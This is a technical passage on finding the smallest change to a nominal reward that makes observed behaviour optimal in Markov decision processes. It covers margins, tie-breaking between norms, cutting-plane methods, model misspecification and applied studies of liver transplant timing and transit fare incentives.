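Noise makes such trivial results more likely. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* notes that exact inverse methods can return an all-zero objective when the observed solution is not quite optimal. An analyst can avoid this by allowing the behaviour to fall slightly short of the optimum. If the agent that always moves may forgo up to 9/38 (about 0.24) by not staying in A, A's reward can exceed B's by 0.5. The L1 correction is then 0.5 instead of 1, and the corrected reward still differs between the two states.

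### Ties and margins

Every smallest correction leaves the observed policy tied with at least one competitor, as in the daily choice. Any point inside the cone of admissible rewards can be moved closer to the nominal reward without leaving the cone, so the closest point lies on the boundary. The observed policy is therefore optimal under the corrected reward but not uniquely optimal, so we can't use that reward to predict which optimal policy an agent will follow. In the fork, an agent that maximised the corrected reward could equally go left.

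Asking for the observed policy to be strictly better doesn't solve the problem, because Ma and colleagues point out that a smallest correction may then not exist. In the fork, raising r(R) by 1.01 works, and so does 1.001, but 1 itself produces a tie. They instead require a fixed margin ε between the action values, which changes the residual condition for unobserved pairs to

r'(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s) ≤ −ε.

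The equalities for observed pairs stay the same, and the problem remains a linear program. It always has a solution. Ma and colleagues construct one by giving every observed pair a reward of (1 − γ)ε and every other pair −γε. Following the observed policy then has value ε from every state, and deviating once before returning to it has value 0.

In the previous section, a margin of 1 raised the fork's L-infinity size to 0.5. The same margin raises its L1 size from 1 to 10/9 (about 1.11). The L-infinity correction makes going right worth 5 and going left worth 4. It gives L and R the same reward of 0.5, so the whole margin comes from the rewards for the two actions at D.

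Ma and colleagues tested a problem with two states, a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and a discount of 0.9. The target policy was to move at every step. With a margin of 1, the smallest change swapped the two rewards and had an L2 norm of 2. Moving was then worth 10 and staying once was worth 9, which exactly met the margin. Without the margin, setting all four rewards to 0.5 would be enough, and the change would be half as large. The margin doubles the correction here because it equals the original gap between the two actions. In the fork, the original gap was nine times the margin, so the margin increased the correction by only a ninth.

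With a margin, the size of the minimal correction is also no longer proportional to the nominal reward. In the fork with a margin of 1, multiplying the nominal reward by c gives an L1 size of c + 1/9 instead of c. The margin also excludes the all-zero reward, which needs a correction of 1/9, for instance by raising r(R) to 1/9.

The drawback of a margin is that behaviour can need a correction even when it was already optimal. If a person chooses A, worth 1, over B, worth 0.95, a margin of 0.1 requires an L1 correction of 0.05. An analyst who treats every correction as evidence of a mistake should first run the program without a margin, and add one only if the result is a nonzero correction.

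### Margins on action values and on policy scores

Rakhsha and colleagues set the margin on the scores of whole policies, requiring the observed policy to score at least ε more than every other deterministic policy. They prove that it is enough to compare the observed policy with its neighbours, which differ from it in one state. Starting from any other policy, one can restore the observed actions one state at a time without lowering the score. The last policy before the observed one is a neighbour, and it scores at least as well as the starting policy. A margin on scores therefore needs only one inequality for each unobserved pair, as a margin on action values does.

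The two kinds of margin differ by a factor that depends on visits:

observed policy's score − neighbour's score = (neighbour's visits to s) × (value of s − action value of a in s).

A score margin of ε requires an action-value margin of ε divided by the neighbour's visits to s. The transition probabilities determine those visits, so the divisor is a known constant and the constraint is still linear in the rewards.

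For the fork started at D, scaled visits to D are 0.1, so a score margin of 0.1 corresponds to an action-value margin of 1, which gives the L1 size of 10/9. A score margin of 1 corresponds to an action-value margin of 10. The correction must then close a gap of 19, and its size is 19/9 (about 2.11) in L1 and 0.95 in L-infinity. Two analysts who both report "a margin of 1" may therefore have solved different problems.

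The difference grows when the agent rarely makes the choice. If the process starts at D only 1% of the time and otherwise in L or R, scaled visits to D fall to 0.001, and a score margin of 0.1 requires an action-value margin of 100. The L1 correction rises to 109/9, or about 12.1, mostly to protect a choice that hardly affects the total score. An action-value margin of 1 would still require a correction of only 10/9, because that margin doesn't depend on where the process starts.

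Score margins suit the setting Rakhsha and colleagues designed them for, because any learner's policy that scores within ε of the best must be the target policy. A limit on how often the learner acts suboptimally therefore also limits how often it departs from the target. For explaining observed behaviour, an action-value margin is usually easier to justify, because it expresses how clearly the agent should prefer its action each time it makes the choice.

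Score margins also require every policy to visit every state. The fork violates this condition when it starts at D. If L had two actions, two policies that both went right at D but differed in L would have the same score under every reward, so no correction could separate them. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, drop this condition by requiring the target action only in states that the target policy visits. They note that Rakhsha and colleagues' method does not apply to this more general problem, and they give an efficient approximate algorithm for it.

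### Choosing among equally small corrections

The smallest L1 corrections of the fork give L and R any common reward x between 0 and 1, so simplex and interior-point solvers can return different answers. Two simplex solvers can also return different answers, because whether each stops at x = 0 or x = 1 can depend on its starting point, its rule for choosing the next corner, or the order in which the analyst listed the states. A small change in the weights can also affect the result. If R has a weight of 1.01 and L has a weight of 1, lowering r(L) by 1 becomes the only smallest correction. An analyst who then concluded that the agent had lost interest in L would be relying on a 1 per cent difference in weights.

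One remedy is to minimise the two norms in turn. The analyst first finds the smallest L1 size, then minimises the largest change while keeping the L1 size at that minimum. In the fork, this gives x = 0.5. The opposite order removes the needless changes that the L-infinity norm allows. For the fork with an unconnected state U, it keeps the reward of U at 5. For the two separate forks with nominal rewards of 1 and 0.2 in L, each change in the larger fork is 0.45, for a total of 1.8. The L1 step then corrects the smaller fork with a total change of 0.2. The overall change is 2, whereas a corner solution of the L-infinity program alone would have an overall change of at least 3.15.

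A tie can remain after both steps, because the smaller fork's 0.2 can come from L, from R, or from both. Minimising the sum of squared changes as a last step always leaves exactly one answer, because if two different corrections had equal sums of squares, their midpoint would have a smaller sum. Here, this last step would divide the 0.2 equally between L and R.

The analyst can also trade one norm against the other. In the fork, let m be the largest change, between 0.45 and 0.5. Changing L and R by m each closes 18m of the gap, and changes at D must close the remaining 9 − 18m. The smallest sum of changes is therefore

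2m + 9 − 18m = 9 − 16m.

Lowering the largest change, m, by 0.01 adds 0.16 to the sum. If the analyst minimises the sum plus λ times m, the solution has m = 0.5 for any λ below 16 and m = 0.45 for any λ above 16. The analyst can get a compromise, such as m = 0.47 with a sum of 1.48, by limiting one norm and minimising the other.

*Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* compares two similar methods, a weighted sum and a tolerance, for balancing closeness to the nominal objective against the optimality of the observed solution. On 177 integer programming instances, the tolerance method brought the observed solution within 1 per cent of optimal in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 79 per cent for the weighted sum. When the required gap was a thousand times smaller, the weighted sum succeeded in 59 per cent of cases and the tolerance method in 43 per cent. These results therefore give no general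 reason to prefer either method.

Another option is to choose an interior point, such as the analytic centre. For the fork's L1 corrections, the analytic centre maximises the product of the remaining slacks, which is proportional to x(1 − x), so it also gives x = 0.5. But this answer depends on how the analyst writes the constraints. If the analyst repeats the inequality that contributes the factor x, the product becomes x²(1 − x) and the centre moves to x = 2/3, although the set of corrections is the same.

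For interpretation, it is often better to report the full range of changes that each reward can undergo while the total L1 size stays at its minimum. For each state-action pair, solving two more linear programs gives the smallest and largest change. In the fork, r(L) can fall by up to 1, r(R) can rise by up to 1, and the rewards at D cannot change. With 10 states and 4 actions, this takes 80 more linear programs, each about as large as the original.

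### When any of several policies will do

Sometimes the analyst knows only which actions the agent avoids. Suppose the fork has another absorbing state, R2, with a nominal reward of 0, and the analyst can tell that the agent did not go left but not whether it went to R or R2. Raising either r(R) or r(R2) by 1 would explain the observation. The average of these two corrections gives R and R2 a reward of 0.5 each, so going left to L, which is worth 1 per step, is again the best choice. The set of rewards that explain the observation is therefore not convex, and a single linear program cannot describe it.

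For this small example, the analyst can solve one program for each policy and keep the smallest correction. With 10 states and two possible actions in each, there are 1,024 programs, and with 100 states there are more than 10³⁰. Banihashem and colleagues prove that no clever shortcut exists in general, unless P = NP. They look for the smallest reward change under which every nearly optimal policy takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. Finding this change is NP-hard, and so is approximating its size within a factor of

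√((number of state-action pairs)^(1 − p)), for any constant p between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a known hard problem: choosing three-element sets that cover every item exactly once. The result holds for every fixed discount strictly between 0 and 1 and every positive margin. It also extends to the version where the analyst chooses one permitted policy and finds the smallest change that makes an agent adopt it. As with the bonus problem of Ben-Porat and colleagues, the problem is no longer hard once the observed behaviour fixes the policy.

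Banihashem and colleagues measure changes with the L2 norm. For N state-action pairs, the L1 and L-infinity norms of a change can each differ from its L2 norm by a factor of up to √N. This is larger than the factor in the theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't establish how hard the problem is under those norms.

The problem becomes easy when actions do not affect transitions, because the analyst can treat each state separately. The policy that needs the smallest correction then takes the permitted action with the highest nominal reward in each state. For example, if a person chooses daily among actions with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, they might have taken either the 0.8 action or the 0.3 action. Without a margin, justifying the 0.8 action means changing its reward and the best action's reward to 0.9, a correction with an L2 size of about 0.14. Justifying the 0.3 action means changing its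 reward and the rewards of both better actions to 0.7, a correction with an L2 size of about 0.51.

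## Computing the correction with many states or estimated dynamics

The examples so far have had few states and known transition probabilities. In applications, there may be too many states to list, and the analyst usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from data.

### How large the linear programs are

With S states and A actions, the L1 program has SA + S unknowns (a reward change for each state-action pair and a value for each state) and 2SA inequalities. The L-infinity program has S + 1 unknowns and SA + S inequalities. For example, a 100 by 100 grid with four moves per cell has 10,000 states and 40,000 state-action pairs. For this grid, the L1 program has 50,000 unknowns and 80,000 inequalities, and the L-infinity program has 10,001 unknowns and 50,000 inequalities.

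The amount of computation also depends on how many next states each action can lead to. If a move can end only in the same cell or one of its four neighbours, each L1 inequality involves at most six unknowns, so the whole program has at most 480,000 coefficients. If every move could end in any cell, it would have about 800 million.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. A shop that tracks 100 possible stock levels for each of three products has a million states, and with six products it has a trillion. No solver can store a separate value for each of a trillion states, although the shop may still have a good method for choosing its orders.

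### Adding competitors one at a time

The cutting-plane method uses whatever method already solves the ordinary decision problem. It works with the competing-policy form of the constraints, but adds them only as they are needed:

1. Start with the nominal reward as the current reward.
2. Find the best policy under the current reward. If the observed policy earns as much, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the constraint that the observed policy must earn at least as much as this competitor.
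4. Find the reward closest to the nominal one that satisfies all the constraints so far, and return to step 2.

Chan and colleagues credit the method to Wang (2009), who designed it for problems with integer variables. Step 4 is a linear program under either the L1 or the L-infinity norm, and Bulut and Ralphs (2021) write out both versions in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*.

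In the fork, the first competitor goes left and gives the only constraint. Step 4 therefore returns one of the smallest corrections found earlier, such as raising r(R) to 1 under the L1 norm. The two actions then tie, and the method stops after one constraint under either norm.

The analyst should compare total rewards rather than policies in step 2, because the solver may return "left" again when the two actions tie. *Gap-gradient methods for solving generalized mixed integer inverse optimization* (2024) describes another valid rule, which is to stop when the solver returns a competitor already on the list. That rule may take longer if the solver finds a new competitor that only ties.

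The earlier example of a person assigned for life to one of two daily choices, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, requires two constraints. The best competitor takes A in both choices, and step 4 satisfies the resulting constraint by changing only the first choice, by 10/9 (about 1.11). This overcorrects the first choice and leaves the second unchanged, so the next competitor takes A only in the second. With both constraints, the smallest correction changes each choice by 1, for a total of 2.

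The distance found in step 4 never decreases from one round to the next. It also never exceeds the size of the smallest correction, because some constraints may still be missing, so an analyst who stops early has a lower bound on that size. Adding the bonus-only correction to the current reward gives an admissible reward and an upper bound. After the first round of the two-choice example, the missing bonus is 1, so the size of the smallest correction lies between 1.11 and 2.11.

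Each round adds a competitor that shows the current reward is not admissible, so no competitor appears twice and the method must end. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* notes that the number of rounds can be exponential in general. Ahuja and Orlin's polynomial-time result relies on the ellipsoid method, which picks its trial rewards differently.

Looking for competitors close to the observed solution can save time, and Chan and colleagues report that these are often enough in integer problems. In a Markov decision process that can start in any state, the observed policy's neighbours, which differ from it in one state, are always enough. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 30 neighbours, so the method adds at most 30 constraints.

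The direct linear program is simpler when the process is small enough to write out. The cutting-plane method is more useful when the reward depends on a few feature weights and there are too many states to list. Step 4 then has only a few unknowns, and the analyst needs only the feature totals of each policy. However, if the solver in step 2 misses a better competitor, the method stops too soon and returns a reward that is not admissible.

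*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) applies the scheme to many observed decisions at once, with a linear program in step 4. It adds a constraint only when a competitor beats an observed decision by more than an allowance. It stops when no competitor exceeds the allowance, when the results barely change over several rounds, or when it reaches a round limit. Only the first stopping condition shows that every observed decision is within its allowance.

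### When the transition probabilities are wrong

Both methods treat the transition probabilities as known, and small errors in them can change which reward the analyst corrects. Suppose the stay in L ends with probability 0.1 after each step, and the reward is fixed at zero from then on. The value of a stay in L, measured from arrival, is then r(L)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and its weight in the fork's constraint falls from 9 to 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. The table also shows the case where the stay in R ends this way instead.

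| Transition model | Weight of L | Weight of R | Smallest L1 correction | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both permanent | 9 | 9 | total of 1, divided freely between L and R | 0.45 |
| L can end | 4.74 | 9 | raise r(R) by 0.53 | 0.30 |
| R can end | 9 | 4.74 | lower r(L) by 1 | 0.57 |

Once the weights of L and R differ, the L1 correction changes only the reward with the larger weight. Even a 0.001 probability that L ends is enough, since the weight of L is then 8.92 and the only minimal correction raises r(R) by 0.99. An error too small to detect in most data could therefore lead an analyst to conclude that the agent has come to like R, or that it has lost interest in L. The L-infinity correction is steadier here because it changes the same four rewards in the same directions under all three models, though by different amounts.

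A correction computed from the wrong model may also fail to explain the behaviour. If L is permanent but the analyst believes it can end, the correction raises r(R) only to 0.53. Going right is then worth 4.74, while going left is still worth 9.

The opposite error can produce a correction where none is needed. Suppose R has a nominal reward of 0.6 per step and L actually ends with probability 0.1. Going right is worth 5.4 and going left 4.74, so the agent correctly goes right. An analyst who thinks L is permanent values going left at 9 and reports an L1 correction of 0.4.

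One safeguard is to require the observed policy to be optimal under each of several plausible transition models. The corrected reward is the same in all of them, but each model has its own value function, which adds S unknowns per model. The problem is still a linear program. For the three models in the table, the smallest L1 correction lowers r(L) by 1, which makes going right optimal under all three.

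Similar problems arise in inverse reinforcement learning without a nominal reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for the standard models of how behaviour follows from reward, a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities can lead to a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward. Potential shaping helps explain why. With a discount of 0.9, adding 9 to r(D,left) and subtracting 1 from r(L) leaves the value of going left unchanged if L is permanent, but raises it by 4.26 if L can end. The paper adds that its result requires the optimal policies to match exactly, and that small errors in the model will presumably still give similar policies.

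Skalse and Abate (2024), however, conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The distance between two reward tables is also a poor guide to how much such an error matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that two rewards a small L2 distance apart can be very dissimilar, and vice versa. In the fork, for example, raising r(R) to 0.99 instead of 1 changes one entry by 0.01 but makes going left the only optimal action.

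### Guarantees for continuous states and actions

If a state or action can take a continuous range of values, the linear program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. Chan and colleagues report that Ghate (2015) handled problems with countably many unknowns and constraints, using an algorithm that converges to the solution when strong duality holds.

Kamoutsi and colleagues treat continuous spaces by sampling. They write the cost and the value function as weighted sums of n_c and n_u chosen basis functions, which leaves finitely many unknowns. They then impose the inequalities only at N randomly drawn state-action pairs, and minimise the largest violation. Their first guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the transition law and the observed policy, which is optimal, and that:

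- the states and actions form closed, bounded sets in ordinary Euclidean space;
- costs and expected next values are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a bounded rate as the state and action change;
- a sampled pair falls within distance q of any given pair with probability greater than g(q), where g is strictly increasing;
- the absolute weights in each sum add up to at most θ, the value functions include a constant, and θ exceeds 1/((1 − γ) × dimension), where the dimension counts state and action coordinates together;
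- a tie-breaking rule makes the solution of the sampled program unique.

Let n = n_c + n_u + 1 and p = g(ε/Λ), where Λ bounds how fast the constraints can change between neighbouring pairs. The theorem requires N to be large enough that

Σ_{i=0}^{n} C(N,i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ δ,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned cost satisfies the optimality conditions at every pair up to an error of ε plus the violation found in the sampled program. The bound given earlier for solver tolerances turns this error into a limit on the observed policy's shortfall.

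A simple upper bound quoted in the paper gives about 14,400 samples for 9 cost functions, 3 value functions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension because p scales as ε raised to the power of the dimension. Halving ε requires about four times as many samples in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten.

A second theorem covers an unknown transition law and policy. The analyst then needs recorded behaviour and a simulator that returns a random next state for any pair. The number of recorded runs must be at least

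8 K² θ² n_c ln(8n_c/δ) / ((1 − γ)² ε²),

where K is the largest absolute value of any cost basis function. Each run must last log(2/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 300 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. In tests on a one-dimensional control problem, far fewer samples were enough than the theorems require.

Kamoutsi and colleagues rule out constant costs by requiring the slack, summed over all pairs, to equal one. They do not measure distance from a nominal reward. An analyst could minimise the distance from nominal weights and keep the sampled inequalities, but the theorems do not cover that version.

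### Recorded behaviour without a simulator

Often the analyst has only recordings of the agent. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, assume finite states and actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and N independent recordings of H steps each. They estimate occupancies and transitions from counts, and relax the conservation law so that sampling errors do not rule out valid policies. Linear inequalities then describe all rewards under which the demonstrator appears to be within a chosen ε_g of optimal.

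With occupancies scaled to sum to one, their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − 3δ, no competitor in a comparison set beats the demonstrator by more than

ε_g + (1 + B)γ^H + (1 − γ^H) √(2 ln(1/δ)/N) + B(1 − γ^H) √(2SA ln(2/δ)/N).

The comparison set contains policies that visit each state-action pair at most B times as often as the demonstrator does. With 10 states and 4 actions, if the demonstrator visits all 40 pairs equally often, B must be 40 for the set to include every policy. With δ = 0.05 and a million long recordings, the bound is then about 0.69 plus ε_g, when total rewards lie between −1 and 1.

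The paper defines the ratio of visits as zero at pairs the demonstrator never visits, so the comparison set formally includes policies that leave the recorded pairs. The guarantee can't hold for these policies. For example, if every recording of the fork goes right, a reward of −1 for going right and for each step in R meets all the conditions once N and H are large. But going left would be better, because the method gives unrecorded pairs a reward of zero. The theorem is sound only for competing policies that stay on recorded pairs, and there are none if the demonstrator always takes the same action in each state.

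The paper has no nominal reward either, and selects a reward by maximising the demonstrator's lead over a poor policy, such as random choice. Minimising the distance from r0 over the same set would be a linear program, but it would replace the nominal reward of every unrecorded pair with zero. In the fork this lowers r(L) from 1 to 0, which happens to be one of the smallest L1 corrections. In a larger process it would also remove rewards that the behaviour gives no reason to change.

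### Demonstrators who are not optimal

In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues replace exact optimality with a declared limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. For demonstrator k, with occupancy measure d_k scaled to sum to one and limit ε_k, the condition is

(1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s) v(s) − Σ_s,a r(s,a) d_k(s,a) ≤ ε_k,

together with the usual inequalities on v. All demonstrators share one reward and one value function, so each adds a single linear constraint. The main assumption is that the declared limits are honest: they must not exclude any reward in the target set, whose rewards all make the true optimal policy optimal.

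The paper measures error by the largest shortfall of the optimal policy under any reward that remains. One theorem bounds this error by the smallest value of

(sum of absolute differences between d and the optimal occupancy) + ε

over all weighted averages (d, ε) of the demonstrators' occupancies and limits. Take a demonstrator in the fork who goes right nine times out of ten, when always going right is optimal. Since the paper's rewards are non-negative and sum to one, an honest limit is 0.09. The occupancies differ by 0.2, so the bound is 0.29. A direct calculation gives an error of 0.1.

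Another theorem does not need a nearly optimal demonstrator. Consider any reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reward r', under which the optimal policy is optimal, such that

- demonstrator k's shortfall under r' is between ε_k − δ and ε_k, and
- the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r'.

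Under r̃, the demonstrator's shortfall is the optimal policy's shortfall, which exceeds δ, plus the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator, which exceeds ε_k − δ. The total exceeds ε_k, so the demonstrator's constraint excludes r̃. If every such r̃ is excluded in this way, the error is at most δ.

The paper's constraint can be used directly in minimal correction, although the paper does not measure distance from a nominal reward. If the agent in the fork may forgo up to 1.8 in discounted reward, the correction has to close a gap of 7.2 instead of 9. Its L1 size falls from 1 to 0.8 and its L-infinity size from 0.45 to 0.36.

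### When a linear reward model permits the change

When rewards are weighted sums of features, there may be no correction that makes the observed policy strictly best. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study processes with a fixed number of steps H in which both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. At step h, the reward is φ(s,a)·θ_h, where the feature vector φ(s,a) has length at most 1 and the weight vector θ_h has length at most √d. Their test finds new weights θ'_h that

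maximise ε, subject to

- the target action's value exceeding every other action's by at least ε in each state and step that the target policy reaches,
- the target actions keeping their nominal rewards there, and
- each θ'_h having length at most √d.

The theorem concerns someone who alters the rewards a learner receives. They can make any learner with vanishing average regret follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, using changes whose total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, if and only if the largest ε is positive.

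Suppose D has a third action that leads to L or R with equal probability, and whose features are the average of those of "left" and "right". Action values in these processes are linear in the features, so the new action's value is always the average of the other two. It can equal them but never exceed both. If each state-action pair had its own reward, the analyst could make the new action the best one by raising its reward.

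A correction may exist even when the test fails, because the test holds the target actions' rewards fixed. Suppose there is a single choice between A and the target action B, and each action's reward is a weight times one feature, which equals 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The weight starts at 1. Holding B's reward at 0.5 keeps the weight at 1, so A stays better by 0.5. If B's reward can change, any negative weight makes B strictly better.

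The test maximises the margin and does not minimise the distance from the nominal reward. For the special case of one reward per pair, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also consider an L-infinity limit, under which no reward may change by more than Δ. They give the margin as 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), where Δ₃ is a threshold from earlier work. At a discount of 0.9, raising Δ by one unit adds about 1.05 to this margin. In the fork, raising the limit from 0.45 to 0.5 was enough for a margin of 1, or 20 per unit, so the formula does not give the largest possible margin when all rewards may change.

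## What published studies found

The fork and the daily choice are invented examples, but researchers have also studied changes in reward using real decisions by transplant patients, public transport passengers and intensive-care doctors. Their studies differ in where the nominal reward comes from, how the change is measured and how it is interpreted.

### An early liver transplant

A patient with end-stage liver disease who has a willing living donor can choose when to have the transplant. Alagoz, Maillart and colleagues (2004), in *The Optimal Timing of Living-Donor Liver Transplantation*, modelled this choice as a Markov decision process, and Erkin and colleagues cite their model. The state is the patient's health, measured by a score called MELD. It combines three laboratory results into a number from 6 to 40, where 40 is the sickest. In each period the patient either waits or has the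 transplant. Waiting brings a reward for that period only, and then the patient's health may change. A transplant brings a single reward, the expected total for the rest of the patient's life, and ends the process. The value of health state h is therefore

v(h) = max{ r(h,transplant), r(h,wait) + γ Σ_h' P(h'|h) v(h') }.

Alagoz and colleagues estimated the model from the records of 28,717 patients across the United States and 3,009 at a large transplant centre in Pittsburgh. They found that having the transplant as soon as a donor comes forward was typically not optimal. An immediate transplant gives up the time the patient could still have lived before the operation.

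Erkin and colleagues used a nominal reward that counted every expected day of life equally. They report results for one patient, who had the transplant earlier than this reward recommends. The correction did not change the post-transplant values, which the researchers call surprising. It lowered the pre-transplant values, and the corrected values varied with the patient's health.

They offer two explanations, which could both be true. The patient may have had a poor quality of life while ill, or may have wanted to get the decision over with. We can't tell these apart from the choice of date, because each makes a day of waiting worth less.

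Buch (2014), in *A POMDP Approach for Imputing Rewards to Time-Dependent Breast Cancer Screening Policies*, says that the study applied Ahuja and Orlin's inverse linear program and measured distance with the L1 norm. It is less clear which changes the program allowed. The conference abstract mentions "constrained perturbations" without listing the constraints. Neither the abstract of a later dissertation, Erkin (2012), *Eliciting Patient Preferences and Placing Expedited Organs*, nor Buch's account mentions any constraints.

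One natural constraint comes from the definition of a quality-adjusted day. Alagoz and colleagues explain that the patient gives each health state a quality score between zero, for death, and one, for perfect health. If the program kept to this range, no corrected value could be higher than the nominal one.

### Why the correction fell on waiting

The L1 norm may explain why the post-transplant values stayed the same. Suppose a patient who waits has a 1 per cent chance each day of moving to a sicker state, where the patient always has the transplant. The wait then lasts 100 days on average. An early transplant gives 5,000 expected days of life and a late one gives 4,950. Without discounting, waiting is worth 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 days, 50 more than an early transplant. If the patient has the transplant early anyway, the correction has to close that gap.

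Raising the value of an early transplant or lowering the value of a late one would each take a change of 50. But a patient who waits collects the daily waiting reward 100 times, so lowering that reward by 0.5 is enough. The smallest L1 correction therefore halves the daily waiting reward and leaves both transplant values unchanged, just as the fork's smallest L1 corrections left the rewards at D unchanged.

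This result depends on treating life after the transplant as a lump-sum reward. The analyst could instead reward each day after the transplant, starting from a nominal value of 1. These daily rewards could differ between early and late transplants, or be the same for both.

| Reward after the transplant | Smallest L1 correction | Smallest L-infinity correction |
|---|---|---|
| One lump sum for each transplant | Lower a day of waiting to 0.5 | Lower a day of waiting to 0.51, raise the early sum by 0.49 and lower the late sum by 0.49 |
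| Separate daily rewards for early and late transplants | Raise a day after an early transplant to 1.01 | Change all three daily rewards by about 0.005 |
| The same daily reward for both | Lower a day of waiting to 0.5 | Lower a day of waiting to 0.67 and raise a day after a transplant to 1.33 |

In the second row, the L1 correction doesn't change the value of waiting. The patient will live about 5,000 days after an early transplant, so a tiny change in the value of each of those days closes the gap. An analyst using that model would conclude that the patient valued life after an early transplant slightly more, not that the patient disliked waiting. Limiting quality scores to 1 would rule out this correction, but the next smallest correction would lower the value of a day after a late transplant by about 0.01 and still leave the value of waiting unchanged.

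Neither Erkin and colleagues nor the later studies of passengers and doctors compare the L1 and L-infinity norms on the same behaviour. In this example, the way the model records rewards affects the conclusion more than the norm does. Both norms roughly halve the value of waiting when the model records rewards as lump sums, but leave that value almost unchanged when it records separate daily rewards.

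Buch asked what risks of dying from breast cancer would justify a given screening schedule, such as the American Cancer Society's annual screening from age 40 or the US Preventive Services Task Force's screening every two years from 50 to 74. With no nominal reward to stay close to, Buch chose the risks that put the given schedule as far as possible ahead of the next best one, much as Ng and Russell did for rewards. This rule favours risks that make the schedule clearly best, even if much smaller changes to existing estimates would also justify it.

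### Other explanations of early transplants

In *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients*, Batun, Schaefer and Roberts (2010) asked whether patients' attitudes to risk could explain early transplants without changing the value of a day. They studied 468 patients who received a living-donor transplant between 2001 and 2008, and looked for the attitude to risk that would make each patient's decision optimal.

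Just 61 patients chose the time that maximised their life expectancy. A dislike of risk could explain the decisions of another 157. Only a preference for risk could explain the decisions of the remaining 250, more than half of the group. Batun and colleagues conclude that attitudes to risk can't fully explain the timing.

Kaufman, Schaefer and Roberts (2017), in *Living-Donor Liver Transplantation Timing Under Ambiguous Health State Transition Probabilities*, questioned the transition probabilities instead. Data on the sickest patients are scarce. Of the 233,817 observations used to estimate transitions for patients with hepatitis infections, only 142 were at the highest MELD score. Only 14 of those ended in death by the next day, too few to give a reliable death rate.

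Kaufman and colleagues calculated the best policy for a cautious patient, who assumes the worst course of disease that is statistically plausible given the data. They proved that greater uncertainty makes this patient choose a transplant sooner, while in better health. For 26.7 per cent of patients, the cautious policy came closer to the actual decision than the standard policy did. But 53.5 per cent had the transplant earlier than the most cautious policy recommended.

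Risk attitudes and uncertain disease progression therefore leave many early transplants unexplained. An admissible reward always exists, so a reward correction could fit every patient in these studies. A good fit alone doesn't show that the patient's values caused the early transplant.

### Paying passengers to change their routes

People can also change rewards to influence behaviour. In *Transforming Policy via Reward Advancement*, Wu, Li and Luo (2019) looked for the lowest-cost extra rewards, such as fare discounts, that would lead passengers to follow a target policy. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate real passengers' nominal reward from past trips.

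Their model doesn't assume that people always choose the best action. A person in state s takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(Q(s,a')),

where Q(s,a) is the expected total reward of taking a and then continuing with the same policy. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance. For example, if two actions both have a reward of 3 and lead to the same place, the person takes each half of the time. Lowering one reward to 2 raises the probability of the other action to 73 per cent.

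In this model, choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another. The difference between two actions' values is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that a change in rewards produces the target policy exactly when it changes the action values by

ΔQ(s,a) = ln π_target(a|s) − Q0(s,a) + β(s),

where Q0 is the action value under the nominal reward and the target policy, and β(s) is any number chosen for each state. The choice of β is an instance of potential shaping, so it doesn't affect behaviour. Everything else in the formula is fixed. Under exact optimality, by contrast, an analyst could also choose how much worse each unobserved action was.

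Suppose the agent in the fork goes right 90 per cent of the time. Going right must then be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than going left. Under the nominal reward it is worth 9 less, so a correction must raise its relative value by about 11.2. The smallest L1 size is 11.2/9, or about 1.24, and the smallest L-infinity size is 11.2/20, or about 0.56. If the agent goes right 99 per cent of the time, the smallest L1 size rises to 1.51. No finite correction could make it go right every time. Probabilistic choice therefore has a similar effect to requiring a margin that grows as the behaviour becomes more consistent.

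Wu and colleagues minimise neither of these norms. Their cost is the expected extra reward that people receive while following the target policy:

Σ_s,a d_target(s,a) × (extra reward for a in s),

where d_target counts the expected visits under that policy. Negative extra rewards, such as higher fares, reduce the cost. Wu and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on each ΔQ, because otherwise a planner could save without limit by charging passengers more and more.

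With a lower limit of zero and discounted payments, the cheapest plan for the 90 per cent target in the fork pays a total of 11.2 to each agent that goes right. The average cost is 0.9 × 11.2, or about 10.1. Paying the full 11.2 at D costs the same as paying 1.24 for each step in R. The L1 norm counts the change to the reward of R only once, so the first plan has a size of 11.2 and the second a size of 1.24.

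The first tests of the method used small grids, one with 45 cells, where an agent collected coloured objects on the way to a destination. The expected cost rose as the target policy moved further from the original one. Estimating the extra rewards from recorded runs required about 5,000 runs for reasonable accuracy.

They then used six months of passenger records from Shenzhen, China, covering the opening of a new subway line in 2016. They learned passengers' rewards from trips before the line opened, using features such as fares, travel times and waiting times. They calculated the extra reward for each option from the changes the line made to these features, and predicted passengers' new choices. The predictions were close to the choices passengers made after the line opened.

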